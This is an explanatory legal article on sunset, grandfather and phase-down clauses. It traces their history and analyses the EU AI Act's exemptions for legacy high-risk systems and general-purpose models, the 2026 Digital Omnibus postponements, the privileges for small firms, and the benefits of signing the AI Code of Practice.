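# Sunset and phase-down clauses for privileges and exemptions in AI law

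## What are sunset clauses, grandfather clauses and phase-downs?

Sunset clauses, grandfather clauses, transition periods and phase-downs are legal provisions that set when a rule takes effect, whom it exempts, and when the exemption ends. Legislators use them when a new rule would heavily burden people already doing what it regulates, or when they cannot be sure the rule will still make sense in ten years. Both reasons apply to artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act exempts many systems that reached the market before its rules began to apply. Companies that sign a code of practice may get lighter supervision. Companies in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing products, may get some rules relaxed for a limited time.

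Each of these is a privilege, meaning any legal advantage that some companies or products hold over others, such as an exemption, a delay, a liability shield or lighter supervision. The word doesn't imply abuse, as there are often good reasons to give established products more time. Any problems tend to arise later, when the reason no longer applies but the advantage remains.

### The four devices

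A grandfather clause exempts whatever existed before a cut-off date from a new rule. In 1972 New Orleans banned food pushcarts from the French Quarter but let vendors stay if they had traded there continuously for at least eight years. Two vendors qualified, each with at least twenty years there. A vendor named Dukes, who had only two years, sued. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that the city could reasonably remove the newer carts first while keeping the look and customs that drew tourists.

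The city had other ways to treat the old carts. A transition period would have given their owners a fixed time, say two years, to comply with the ban. A phase-down (some writers call it a decay provision) would have reduced their right from seven days a week in the first year to four in the second, one in the third, and then none. A sunset clause would have ended the exemption on a set date unless the council renewed it.

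Sunset clauses can end whole laws as well as exemptions. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons had a ten-year limit and expired in 2004. The Cato Institute's 1995 article *Sunrises Without Sunsets* cited the ban as a recent example of a law with a sunset clause, but expressed doubt that such clauses do much in practice.

People confuse transition periods with sunset clauses because both put a date in the law. A transition period gives people time to comply, and its drafters expect no further decision, whereas a sunset clause prompts a later decision because it invites requests for renewal. A legislature can also lengthen a transition period, but only by amending the law.

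These clauses can be combined. A grandfather clause with no sunset is a permanent exemption, though it may dwindle as carts wear out and vendors retire. Adding a sunset gives the exemption an end date, and adding a phase-down reduces it gradually before that date. The US tax law of 2001 combined a phase-down and a sunset in an odd way. It phased the federal estate tax down over ten years until the tax disappeared in 2010, but a sunset clause in the same act would have restored the old tax in full on 1 January 2011. Congress set new rates before that happened.

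### Where the terms come from

The grandfather clause began as a tool of racial exclusion. Between 1890 and 1908, Southern US states adopted literacy tests, poll taxes and other hurdles to voting, and some of them excused men whose ancestors had been able to vote before the Civil War. Oklahoma followed in 1910 with an amendment that required a literacy test but exempted anyone who, on 1 January 1866, was entitled to vote or lived in a foreign country, along with their descendants. The exemption did not mention race, but it left out nearly all Black residents because its date came before the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870, which forbade states to deny the vote on grounds of race. Graber and Whittington, in *American Constitutionalism*, report that as of 1900 only 57 of the 55,684 Black people in Oklahoma met the standard.

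In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause without dissent. According to Wiki Law School's *Constitution of the United States/Fifteenth Amend./Section 1 Right to Vote*, most other states had let their clauses lapse once they had served their purpose, but Oklahoma had made its own permanent. Oklahoma then passed a new statute that let people who had voted in 1914, under the old clause, keep the vote. Other qualified citizens had to register between 30 April and 11 May 1916 or lose the vote permanently, with a little extra time for the sick and the absent. The new exemption was thus based on who had benefited from the void one, and the Court did not strike it down until 1939.

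Temporary laws are much older than the word "sunset". The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Congress timed the Sedition Act of 1798 to expire with President John Adams's term. The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed making expiry routine through a "tenure of statutes" act in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*. Common Cause, a reform group, took up the idea in the 1970s and gave it the catchier name "sunset". Forty years after his book, Lowi complained in *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset* that the idea had lost its substance as it became popular. He had wanted better law rather than smaller government. An agency whose statute was about to expire would have to redraft it clearly, using ten years of experience. The reformers cared more about efficiency and short statutory lifespans.

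Colorado passed the first of the new state laws, *Concerning Regulatory Agencies, and Establishing a System for the Periodic Review*, in 1976. Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) describes such laws as periodic review of state agencies under threat of automatic termination, and reports that 35 states had passed one. LegiSource's *Sunset Review* repeats a state department's account that the term "sunset" originated in Colorado. This may well be compatible with the account that credits Common Cause, since its campaign and Colorado's act date from the same few years.

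Colorado's legislature acted partly because it believed that regulatory agencies "tend to become unnecessarily restrictive", according to findings reproduced by FindLaw. The modern sunset clause therefore began as a way to remove rules from businesses, which is different from using one to take an advantage away from them.

### The vocabulary of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It has already been amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act covers providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based.

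*Article 3* of the Act defines the main roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses an AI system in the course of its work. A firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and the employer who runs applications through it is a deployer. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, and the date when this happens usually determines whether it counts as old. A legacy system is one that a provider placed on the market before the applicable cut-off date.

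Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. It can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks and have their own chapter of duties. Providers of these models may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and those that do are called signatories. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) notes that the Commission presents the code as a practical tool for compliance. Unlike official technical standards, the code gives no legal presumption that a company complies.

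The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and it alone supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises most AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest.

The Act's labels for its privileges can be misleading. In the recitals, which explain the legislators' reasons, "transitional period" refers to the four months that providers of generative AI have to start marking their output, which is a transition period in the ordinary sense. "Grace period" refers to the treatment of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply. Except for systems meant for public authorities, this grace period has no final date. It lasts until someone changes the system's design significantly, so it is a grandfather clause.

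### The six parts of a temporary privilege

Temporary privileges differ in who holds them, their cut-off date, how long they last, whether they shrink over time, their default rule, and who decides on renewal using what evidence. Two exemptions with the same end date can therefore have quite different effects.

The holder of an exemption may be a person, a company or a product, and this affects how far the exemption can spread. In New Orleans it belonged to particular vendors, so the number of exempt vendors could not grow. The AI Act attaches its exemption to a type and model of system, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off may keep selling new units of the same design after it, without the high-risk duties.

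The cut-off date decides who counts as old and who counts as new, and Oklahoma's is the clearest example of a date that favours some people over others without naming anyone. A cut-off can also move. The AI Act ties its cut-off for high-risk systems to the day the high-risk rules begin to apply, so when the legislature postponed those rules in 2026, the cut-off moved too, and some systems that would have counted as new now count as old. A future cut-off also gives companies a reason to release products before it arrives.

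A privilege can last until a fixed date, for a set period after an event, or until an event occurs. Event-based endings are common for older industrial plants, which may lose their exemption from pollution rules when the owner expands them. The weakness of event-based endings is that the holder often controls the event. A plant owner, for example, can keep the exemption by not expanding the plant.

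How long a privilege lasts does not determine whether it shrinks over time. A five-year exemption may keep its full value until its last day or lose a fifth of its original value each year. If it keeps its full value, the holder has as much to lose on the last day as on the first.

The default rule is what happens if nobody decides anything. Colorado's legislature has to pass a bill to keep an agency's regulation going, and if it fails to act, *The Sunset Process*, a summary of the state's law, explains that a one-year wind-up begins. The AI Act handles some of the Commission's own powers the other way round. The Commission may adopt certain detailed rules for five years, and the European Union's amended Article 97 then renews the power for another five, and so on, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Both arrangements have an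 end date on paper. Silence ends the one in Colorado and prolongs the one in Brussels. (The power in Article 97 is not a company's privilege, but a drafter could give an exemption exactly the same default.)

The last step is the decision on renewal. In Colorado, a research office in the Department of Regulatory Agencies carries out the review and the legislature decides (Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, 2026). In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, the legal scholar Frazier says a drafter has to settle how long the evaluation runs, which criteria apply, what majority an extension needs, and whether an extension starts another review period or makes the law permanent. If the drafter leaves these open, Frazier warns, a temporary law may become permanent because politics shift or an evaluation misses something important. When this happens to a privilege, it is called entrenchment.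 Vague clauses also hurt companies, which cannot tell whether to prepare for the rule or wait it out.

Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested whether the evidence condition changes how people see a law. They had 1,639 US adults read laws with no sunset, a standard sunset, or a conditional sunset that depended on an evaluation. Support did not rise overall, though it rose for conservative laws. The laws concerned drug overdoses and the health of people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, so the result is limited evidence about exemptions for companies. It is still a reason not to assume that an end date increases support, although supporters of sunsets often present them as a way to win over doubters, and Frazier too expects that an end date may make bold emergency laws easier to accept.

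### Ending a burden and ending a privilege

Most writing on sunset clauses, Frazier's included, is about rules that impose burdens. Frazier's example is the US rule that a lorry driver who stops must set out warning triangles. The rule made sense when every lorry had a driver, but a driverless lorry might need somebody paid to ride along and do this. Companies gain when such a rule lapses, but they lose when an exemption lapses, because duties they had escaped then apply to them. The same statutory wording can therefore lead companies to lobby for expiry in one case and renewal in the other, and the default rule determines which side has to win a vote.

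| | If nobody acts, it ends | If nobody acts, it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Burden: a rule that companies must follow | Supporters of the rule must win a vote to keep it | Companies must win a vote to repeal it |
| Privilege: an exemption or a delay | Companies must win a vote to extend it | Opponents of the exemption must win a vote to end it |

In principle, the lower left cell is best for anyone who wants a privilege to end, because the holders must act to keep it. But the holders are usually few, they know the date years ahead, and each has a lot at stake. The people who would gain from expiry are scattered, and some, such as companies that do not exist yet, cannot lobby at all. Lowi made a related point that vaguely drafted laws leave matters to bargaining, which favours the rich and well organised. On the other hand, blocking a bill is generally easier than passing one, and competitors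 who already bear the full cost of the rules have a motive to block an extension. These considerations do not settle which side will generally win.

Some clauses are hard to classify because they delay a burden instead of ending one. Frazier also recommends "sunrise clauses", under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. The delay is a privilege for the companies concerned, and it lasts until the regulator is ready unless the drafter adds a final date. The EU postponed its high-risk rules for a similar reason. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for technical standards in May 2023, and according to the European Parliamentary Research Service they missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard. The legislature set new fixed dates instead of making the rules wait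 for the standards. These are December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

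## Which AI systems does the EU AI Act exempt because they came first, and for how long?

Article 111 of the AI Act contains a grandfather clause for legacy high-risk systems, which has no final date for systems in private use. It also contains three other privileges with fixed end dates, one of which expired on 2 December 2026.

### The four groups of older products

Article 111(1) covers AI components of the EU's large shared databases for borders, visas, asylum and policing, such as the Schengen Information System. Components that reached the market or went into service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act. In the meantime, officials who evaluate these databases must take the Act's requirements into account.

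Paragraph 2 covers all other high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers. If a system was on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators "only if" the design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the employers and banks that use a system as well as the company that sells it, because all of them count as operators. On its wording, it exempts them from the whole Act except the outright bans in Article 5, not just the high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, describes these systems as "largely excluded" from the Act. Data protection law still applies to them. The paragraph's only end date is for systems "intended to be used by public authorities", whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

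The duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. Under paragraph 3, providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Paragraph 4, which the European Union added in 2026, gives systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 a four-month transition period for marking AI-generated output. According to Abreu Advogados, the European Commission had proposed a deadline of 2 February 2027, so the negotiators cut the delay from six months to four.

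| | AI in large EU databases | High-risk systems | General-purpose models | Content generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The AI component | The type and model of system, and those who sell or use it | The model, including its provider's later versions | The AI system |
| Cut-off date | 2 August 2027 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
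| How long it lasts | Until 31 December 2030 | Until a significant design change; for public authorities, 2 August 2030 at the latest | Until 2 August 2027 | Until 2 December 2026 |
| Does it shrink? | No | No | No | No |
| If nobody acts | It ends | It continues, except for public authorities | It ends | It has ended |
| Renewal | Only by amending the Act | Private use needs no renewal; the 2030 date moves only by amending the Act | Only by amending the Act | Only by amending the Act |

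It takes a majority in both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states vote, to extend any of the three dated privileges or to end the exemption for high-risk systems in private use, which has no end date.

The 2026 amendments left paragraph 1 unchanged, with an odd result that looks like an oversight. A high-risk component that a border agency puts into one of the databases in October 2027 would miss paragraph 1's August cut-off but meet paragraph 2's December cut-off for listed uses. Because the component is for a public authority, it seems to have to comply by 2 August 2030, almost five months before older components.

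### One sale covers the whole model

Under recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, one unit lawfully sold before the cut-off exempts all later units of the same "type and model", which also need no new certificates. Article 111 itself does not contain this rule.

This works fairly well for machines made in identical copies. It is harder to apply to software, since many vendors run one copy on their own servers for all their customers. The first customer's access would presumably count as the first unit. But the amending regulation does not define "type and model", so a vendor with a basic and a premium edition cannot be sure whether it has one model or two. If they are two models, selling the basic edition in time does not exempt the premium one.

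The word "lawfully" is also less strict than it looks. No high-risk duties apply before the cut-off, so it can only refer to other law, such as the Act's bans, product safety rules or data protection. It is unclear whether a provider that breached data protection law in the first sale would lose the exemption. The rule about types and models appears only in the recital. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but recitals are not binding by themselves.

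### A cut-off that moves with the rules

Until the 2026 amendments, the cut-off for high-risk systems was a fixed date, 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* prints the old wording next to the new, which ties the cut-off to the start of the high-risk rules. (AI in machinery is no longer part of this, as it has left most of the Act. The Commission must write AI requirements into the separate machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.)

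The new wording moved the cut-off along with the rules, so a hiring system first sold in March 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties for as long as its design lasts. If legislators had postponed the rules but kept the old cut-off, its provider would have had to comply from December 2027. The change added sixteen months of new products to the exempt class for the listed uses and two years for regulated products. The rules for regulated products were postponed by only one year, but the old cut-off of August 2026 had applied to them too.

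If the EU postpones the high-risk rules again, the exempt class will grow again, even without an amendment to Article 111.

### Two hiring systems, one day apart

Suppose two companies, A and B, have built hiring systems that read CVs and rank applicants in exactly the same way. Company A sells its first copy in the EU on 1 December 2027, and Company B sells its first a day later.

Company B must meet the high-risk requirements before it sells its system. It has to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the requirements. Providers of hiring systems carry out this assessment themselves. Employers who use the system also have duties, including human oversight. Company A and its customers have none of these duties.

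During 2028 Company A sells the system to 300 more employers. All of them are exempt because they are buying the same type and model. The company also fixes bugs, closes security holes and tidies up the screens. These updates almost certainly don't end the exemption.

In 2029 Company A replaces the ranking component with a large language model and starts to score video interviews. This changes how the system reaches its results and what employers use it for, so it very probably counts as a significant change. Company A must now comply in full and do the assessment that Company B did two years earlier. If Company B makes the same redesign, it must assess its system again. But Company A can keep selling the 2027 version alongside the new one. Nothing in recital 39 prevents this, and the unchanged version would keep its exemption.

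If a city council wants to buy the old version and Company A markets it to public authorities, the company and the council have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The result is less clear if Company A sells only to private employers and the council buys through a reseller. The deadline depends on whom the system is "intended" for, and under the Act the provider generally specifies what a system is for. The deadline may also help private customers indirectly. Once Company A has to make the system compliant for councils, it may find it cheaper to sell everyone the compliant version, though it could sell separate versions instead.

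If Company A never redesigns its product and has no public buyer, it could still be selling the 2027 version in 2035, competing with Company B, which has borne the full cost since its first day. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, on this kind of product. She says a hiring system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it.

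### When does updated software become a new system?

Whether the exemption for high-risk systems ever ends therefore depends largely on what counts as a significant change in design. Article 111 does not define this, but under recital 177 of the 2024 Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

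This definition fits Company B but fits Company A badly, because a legacy system never had an initial conformity assessment, so every change to it counts as unplanned. The system never had to comply with the requirements either, so it is hard to see how a change could affect its compliance. An authority could still check whether the system's purpose changed, which is fairly easy to spot, or ask hypothetically whether the change would have mattered if the provider had once assessed the system. Recital 39 adds to the confusion by using two standards. Further units keep the exemption while the design "remains unchanged", but only a "significant" change brings the duties. An update that changes the design slightly meets neither standard, though the wording of Article 111 itself would leave the exemption in place.

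A vendor may also release fifty small updates in a year, none of them significant compared with the one before, and end up with a system that has little in common with the one it sold in 2027. Article 111 doesn't specify whether to compare each version with its predecessor or with the version on sale at the cut-off. The second comparison makes more sense if the exemption is meant to end at some point, but it requires a record of the December 2027 design, which the Act does not oblige the provider of an exempt system to keep. An authority that investigates in 2031 may have to reconstruct the old design from whatever the vendor saved.

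Systems that keep learning are even harder to judge. If Company A retrains its ranking component every month on new applications without altering the code, one could argue either way about whether the design has changed. Providers of new systems can address this by describing the expected changes in advance in their conformity assessment, but legacy providers have no such document.

The rule also gives providers a reason to leave old systems alone. If Company A finds that its system ranks women too low and that fixing this requires a redesign, it may lose the exemption by making the fix. A small correction, or none, would be cheaper. Discrimination law gives Company A a reason to fix the system anyway, but the Act itself does not. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle several of the points above, though the Court of Justice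 of the European Union has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a general-purpose model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's life. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), describes later development by the original provider as "never a new model".

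According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), a second company that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to modify it becomes the provider of a new model, although its duties cover only the modification. If the original provider used the same number of operations to modify the model, it would still count as the old model.

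The Commission's broad view of what counts as one model affects the 2027 deadline. If a company released a model in spring 2025 and has since trained it further and sold stronger versions under new numbers, all of these versions have until 2 August 2027 to comply, unless the company started again with a new pre-training run. That is generous, given how much a model can improve after pre-training, but limited, since the date is the same for all versions. The broad view also burdens providers, who must keep the documentation up to date for the model's whole life. An equally broad view would do more damage with high-risk systems, because their exemption has no final date.

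The guidelines contain one small grandfather clause that continues after the transition period ends in August 2027 and has no end date. Providers of models from before August 2025 do not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if they cannot do so for past actions, if some of the information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and in their public summary of the training data. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission can revise them.

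### Why the dates moved

The high-risk rules for the listed uses should have started on 2 August 2026. Besides the late standards, recital 40 of the European Union's amending regulation cites the lack of other guidance and the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026) adds that member states had been slow to appoint the bodies that check products before sale. Companies would have faced heavy duties without an agreed way to meet them.

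Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, the rules would have started after the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were available, six months later for the listed uses and twelve months later for regulated products. If no decision came, they would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Tying the start to the decision would have kept the rules from applying before the standards and guidance existed, or long after, and the fixed dates would have kept late standards from delaying the rules indefinitely.

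Companies could not have known when the rules would start until the Commission decided. If the cut-off for legacy systems had moved with the start, a company launching a product in early 2027 could not have known whether it would count as old or new. The Commission would also have been deciding when its own preparations were good enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in a joint opinion of January 2026. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* lists their worry that a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty. ANSPDCP, Romania's data protection authority, reports that the two bodies accepted some of the reasons for delay as at least partly objective. According to DLA Piper,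 they preferred to keep the original timetable or, failing that, to keep any delay as short as possible.

Parliament backed fixed dates in the negotiating position it adopted in March 2026, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, press release). Its deal with the Council on 7 May made the Commission's two backstop dates the actual start dates. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old rules would have started.

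The best argument for a fixed date is probably that companies can plan around it. However, it does not make anyone finish the standards. Recital 40 urges the Commission to have its support measures ready in time, but the rules start in December 2027 even if those measures aren't ready. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same grounds for asking for more time as they had in 2026, and the EU has already extended the deadlines for medical devices more than once.

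### Loophole or legal certainty?

Members of Parliament and campaign groups attacked the exemption during the negotiations. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member, called it "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in an interview with Soares. His main argument was that makers of the riskiest systems have the most duties, so they save the most by selling before the rules start. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, made the same argument and added that "a large part" of the high-risk systems sold before December 2027 would never have to comply.

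After the deal, nine organisations, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, made a similar case in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They call the incentive to sell early "counter-productive" and dispute that the delay gave companies legal certainty, since companies still have to prepare. They argue that timely guidance and properly funded authorities would have done more. Reed Smith notes that in a 2021 joint opinion, when the Act was still a proposal, the EDPB and EDPS had already opposed an exemption for systems on the market.

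Recital 177 justifies the exemption on grounds of legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for the people who already use these systems. The argument is serious, because a company that built a hiring tool in 2022 could not design it to meet requirements that did not yet exist. Some of those requirements concern how a company chose and documented its training data, and a company that kept no records cannot recreate them. If the duties applied at once, the company might have to withdraw a tool that hundreds of employers rely on, even if it does no harm.

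These reasons support giving old systems more time, but it is hard to justify a permanent exemption with them. Applying a new duty to a company's 2031 sales is not strictly retroactive, because it does not make its 2027 sales unlawful. EU law generally allows new rules to govern the future effects of older situations. The legislators evidently saw no bar either, since they set a 2030 deadline for legacy systems intended for public authorities. They also dealt with missing records for general-purpose models by giving providers two years to comply, and the Commission excuses what cannot be done if the provider discloses it. None of the official reasons explains why a bank's credit-scoring system should be treated more leniently than a welfare office's. The recital cites "public accountability" for the stricter treatment of authorities, but a person whom a bank refuses a loan also has an interest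 in how the system reached its result.

The critics' forecasts are also uncertain. Vranken did not say how many systems would escape, and the number depends on how often vendors redesign their products. AI has been changing so fast that a hiring system that keeps its 2027 design may be hard to sell by 2030, in which case competition would end many of the exemptions by forcing vendors to redesign. Products rushed out to beat the deadline also tend to need a redesign soon afterwards. The exemption is probably worth most to vendors of stable systems that customers rarely replace, such as software built deep into a bank's or an insurer's procedures. It is unknown whether these systems are a large part of the market.

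Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. Someone who shares this view has little reason to object to the exemption for old systems, but good reason to expect another request for delay before December 2027.

### Lighter duties for small firms

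The Act also gives smaller companies privileges that have no end date. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover, may document a high-risk system on a simplified form, which the bodies that assess products must accept. SMEs face lower fines too. The 2026 amendments extended both advantages to "small mid-caps", the next size up. According to EDRi, these companies have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover under €150 million, and the thresholds may rise to 1,000 employees and €200 million.

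For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, and now small mid-caps, it is whichever is lower. The change cut the maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million.

A second privilege spread similarly. The 2024 Act let microenterprises, firms with fewer than ten employees, meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. Since July 2026, all SMEs without partner or linked companies may do so. Small mid-caps may not, although the Act's quality management demands on them are supposed to be proportionate to their size. They do get priority access to any regulatory sandbox the AI Office sets up.

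The European Union's reason, in recital 6, is that small mid-caps struggle with paperwork much as smaller firms do, and that a company that outgrows the SME category should not suddenly face the rules for large ones. EDRi objects that size is a poor guide to risk, since a company with several hundred employees can build surveillance tools that harm many people. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection*, the European consumer organisation BEUC also criticises the extension to larger companies.

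A missing end date is easier to defend for privileges based on company size than for the exemptions in Article 111. A small company is no better able to handle paperwork in 2035 than in 2027, while a company that needed time to adapt its product has usually had enough after a few years. Size-based privileges also end when a company outgrows the threshold, unless the threshold rises. The EU raised it in 2026, less than two years after the Act entered into force and before most of the duties these privileges ease had begun to apply.

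## What did companies gain by signing the EU's AI code of practice early, and has it ended?

Companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025 got a year of lenient treatment, which ended on 2 August 2026. This was the only benefit reserved for early signatories, and it was worth little because the AI Office could not have fined anyone during that year. The other benefits continue, and any provider of a general-purpose AI model can get them by signing at any time. The exemptions in Article 111, by contrast, favour products that reached the market early.

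### What the Commission offered

The code came out on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of such models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

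A signatory can show that it meets the Act's duties by following the code. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said it would focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and that it may treat the commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. It did not say how large the reduction could be. The maximum fine for large companies is 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. A 10% reduction in that fine would save it €150 million.

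Companies that do not sign have the same duties, but they must report their measures to the AI Office and show that these are adequate, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, for as long as the models exist. The Commission's reason is that the AI Office will know less about how these companies comply.

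### Three versions of the first-year promise

The Commission published its promise of leniency in at least three versions. The firmest is in a Q&A on the code, written before the Commission's guidelines were ready. In the first year from 2 August 2025, if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would not consider them to have broken the code and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". It would assume good faith and help them comply fully. In a later FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission repeated the assurance about the code but omitted the one about the Act. On its page about how to sign, the European Commission (2025) wrote only that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments.

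The difference matters because the code is voluntary, and the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the code. Only the first version promised leniency about the Act itself. The Q&A is still online, last updated on 20 July 2026, so a signatory might argue that it relied on the firm wording. EU courts protect expectations that an authority has created, but only if its assurances were precise, unconditional and consistent, which is hard to show when there are three different wordings.

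The signing page also gives no end date for the leniency. It justifies the leniency on the grounds that the code was new, and applies it to companies that fall short "immediately after signing". A company that signs in 2027 could try to claim the same leniency but would probably fail, because the Commission said in the other two texts and in the guidelines that it would enforce all the duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

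The duties on providers of general-purpose AI applied to everyone from August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for a year, against signatories or anyone else. *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, therefore overstated the difference when it warned of a possible "two-tier system", in which signatories had a year's shield while other companies faced legal risk at once. The guidelines also offered some patience to companies that had not signed. Any provider that expected difficulties could tell the AI Office how and when it would comply, and the Commission promised "particular consideration" for companies about to release their first model with systemic risk.

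The promise might still have protected signatories from later fines for breaches during the first year. But the Commission said it would fine providers "not fully compliant on that date" (2 August 2026), which suggests it did not plan to punish breaches that companies had already corrected. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, whether or not their provider signed.

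### Which benefits have ended?

| Benefit for signatories | When it ends | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith if they carry out the code incompletely | 2 August 2026 | Ended |
| Following the code as a way to show compliance | When a harmonised standard replaces the code | Continues |
| Supervision centred on the code | No end date | Continues |
| Fewer requests for information and access to models | No end date | Continues |
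| Possible reduction in fines | No end date | Continues |

The second benefit ends when the European standards bodies have written harmonised standards, the EU's official technical standards. The Commission calls the code "a temporary tool" for use until then. Signatories do not control this event, which is an advantage over the exemption for high-risk systems, where the provider decides whether to redesign. But the ending may be years away, because the standards bodies were late with the high-risk standards, and months after the code came out the Commission still had not asked them for one on general-purpose models.

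The lighter supervision depends mainly on the Commission's guidelines, which it can amend or withdraw whenever it sees a need. If it does nothing, the benefit continues. The closest thing to a renewal decision is the AI Office's review of the code, which must happen at least every two years and is first due by the summer of 2027. The Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated version. It is unclear what happens to a company that signed the 2025 text but declines the new one.

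The Commission could also give the code "general validity" throughout the EU. On one reading, the code would then become the only accepted way for any company to show compliance. That would remove most of the difference between signatories and other companies by extending the code to all of them.

### Who signed, and when

The Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 so that it would know who planned to follow the code when the duties began, but it set no deadline, and signatories may withdraw at any time. Apart from the first year's leniency, early signatories may have gained some influence over how the AI Office interprets the code, as the first members of a signatories' taskforce that the office chairs and that works on applying the code consistently. Overall, the benefits depend much more on being a signatory than on having signed early.

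Twenty-six companies signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and small developers such as Pleias. The page gives no reason for the drop. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

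### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected providers to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or met its three chapters another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

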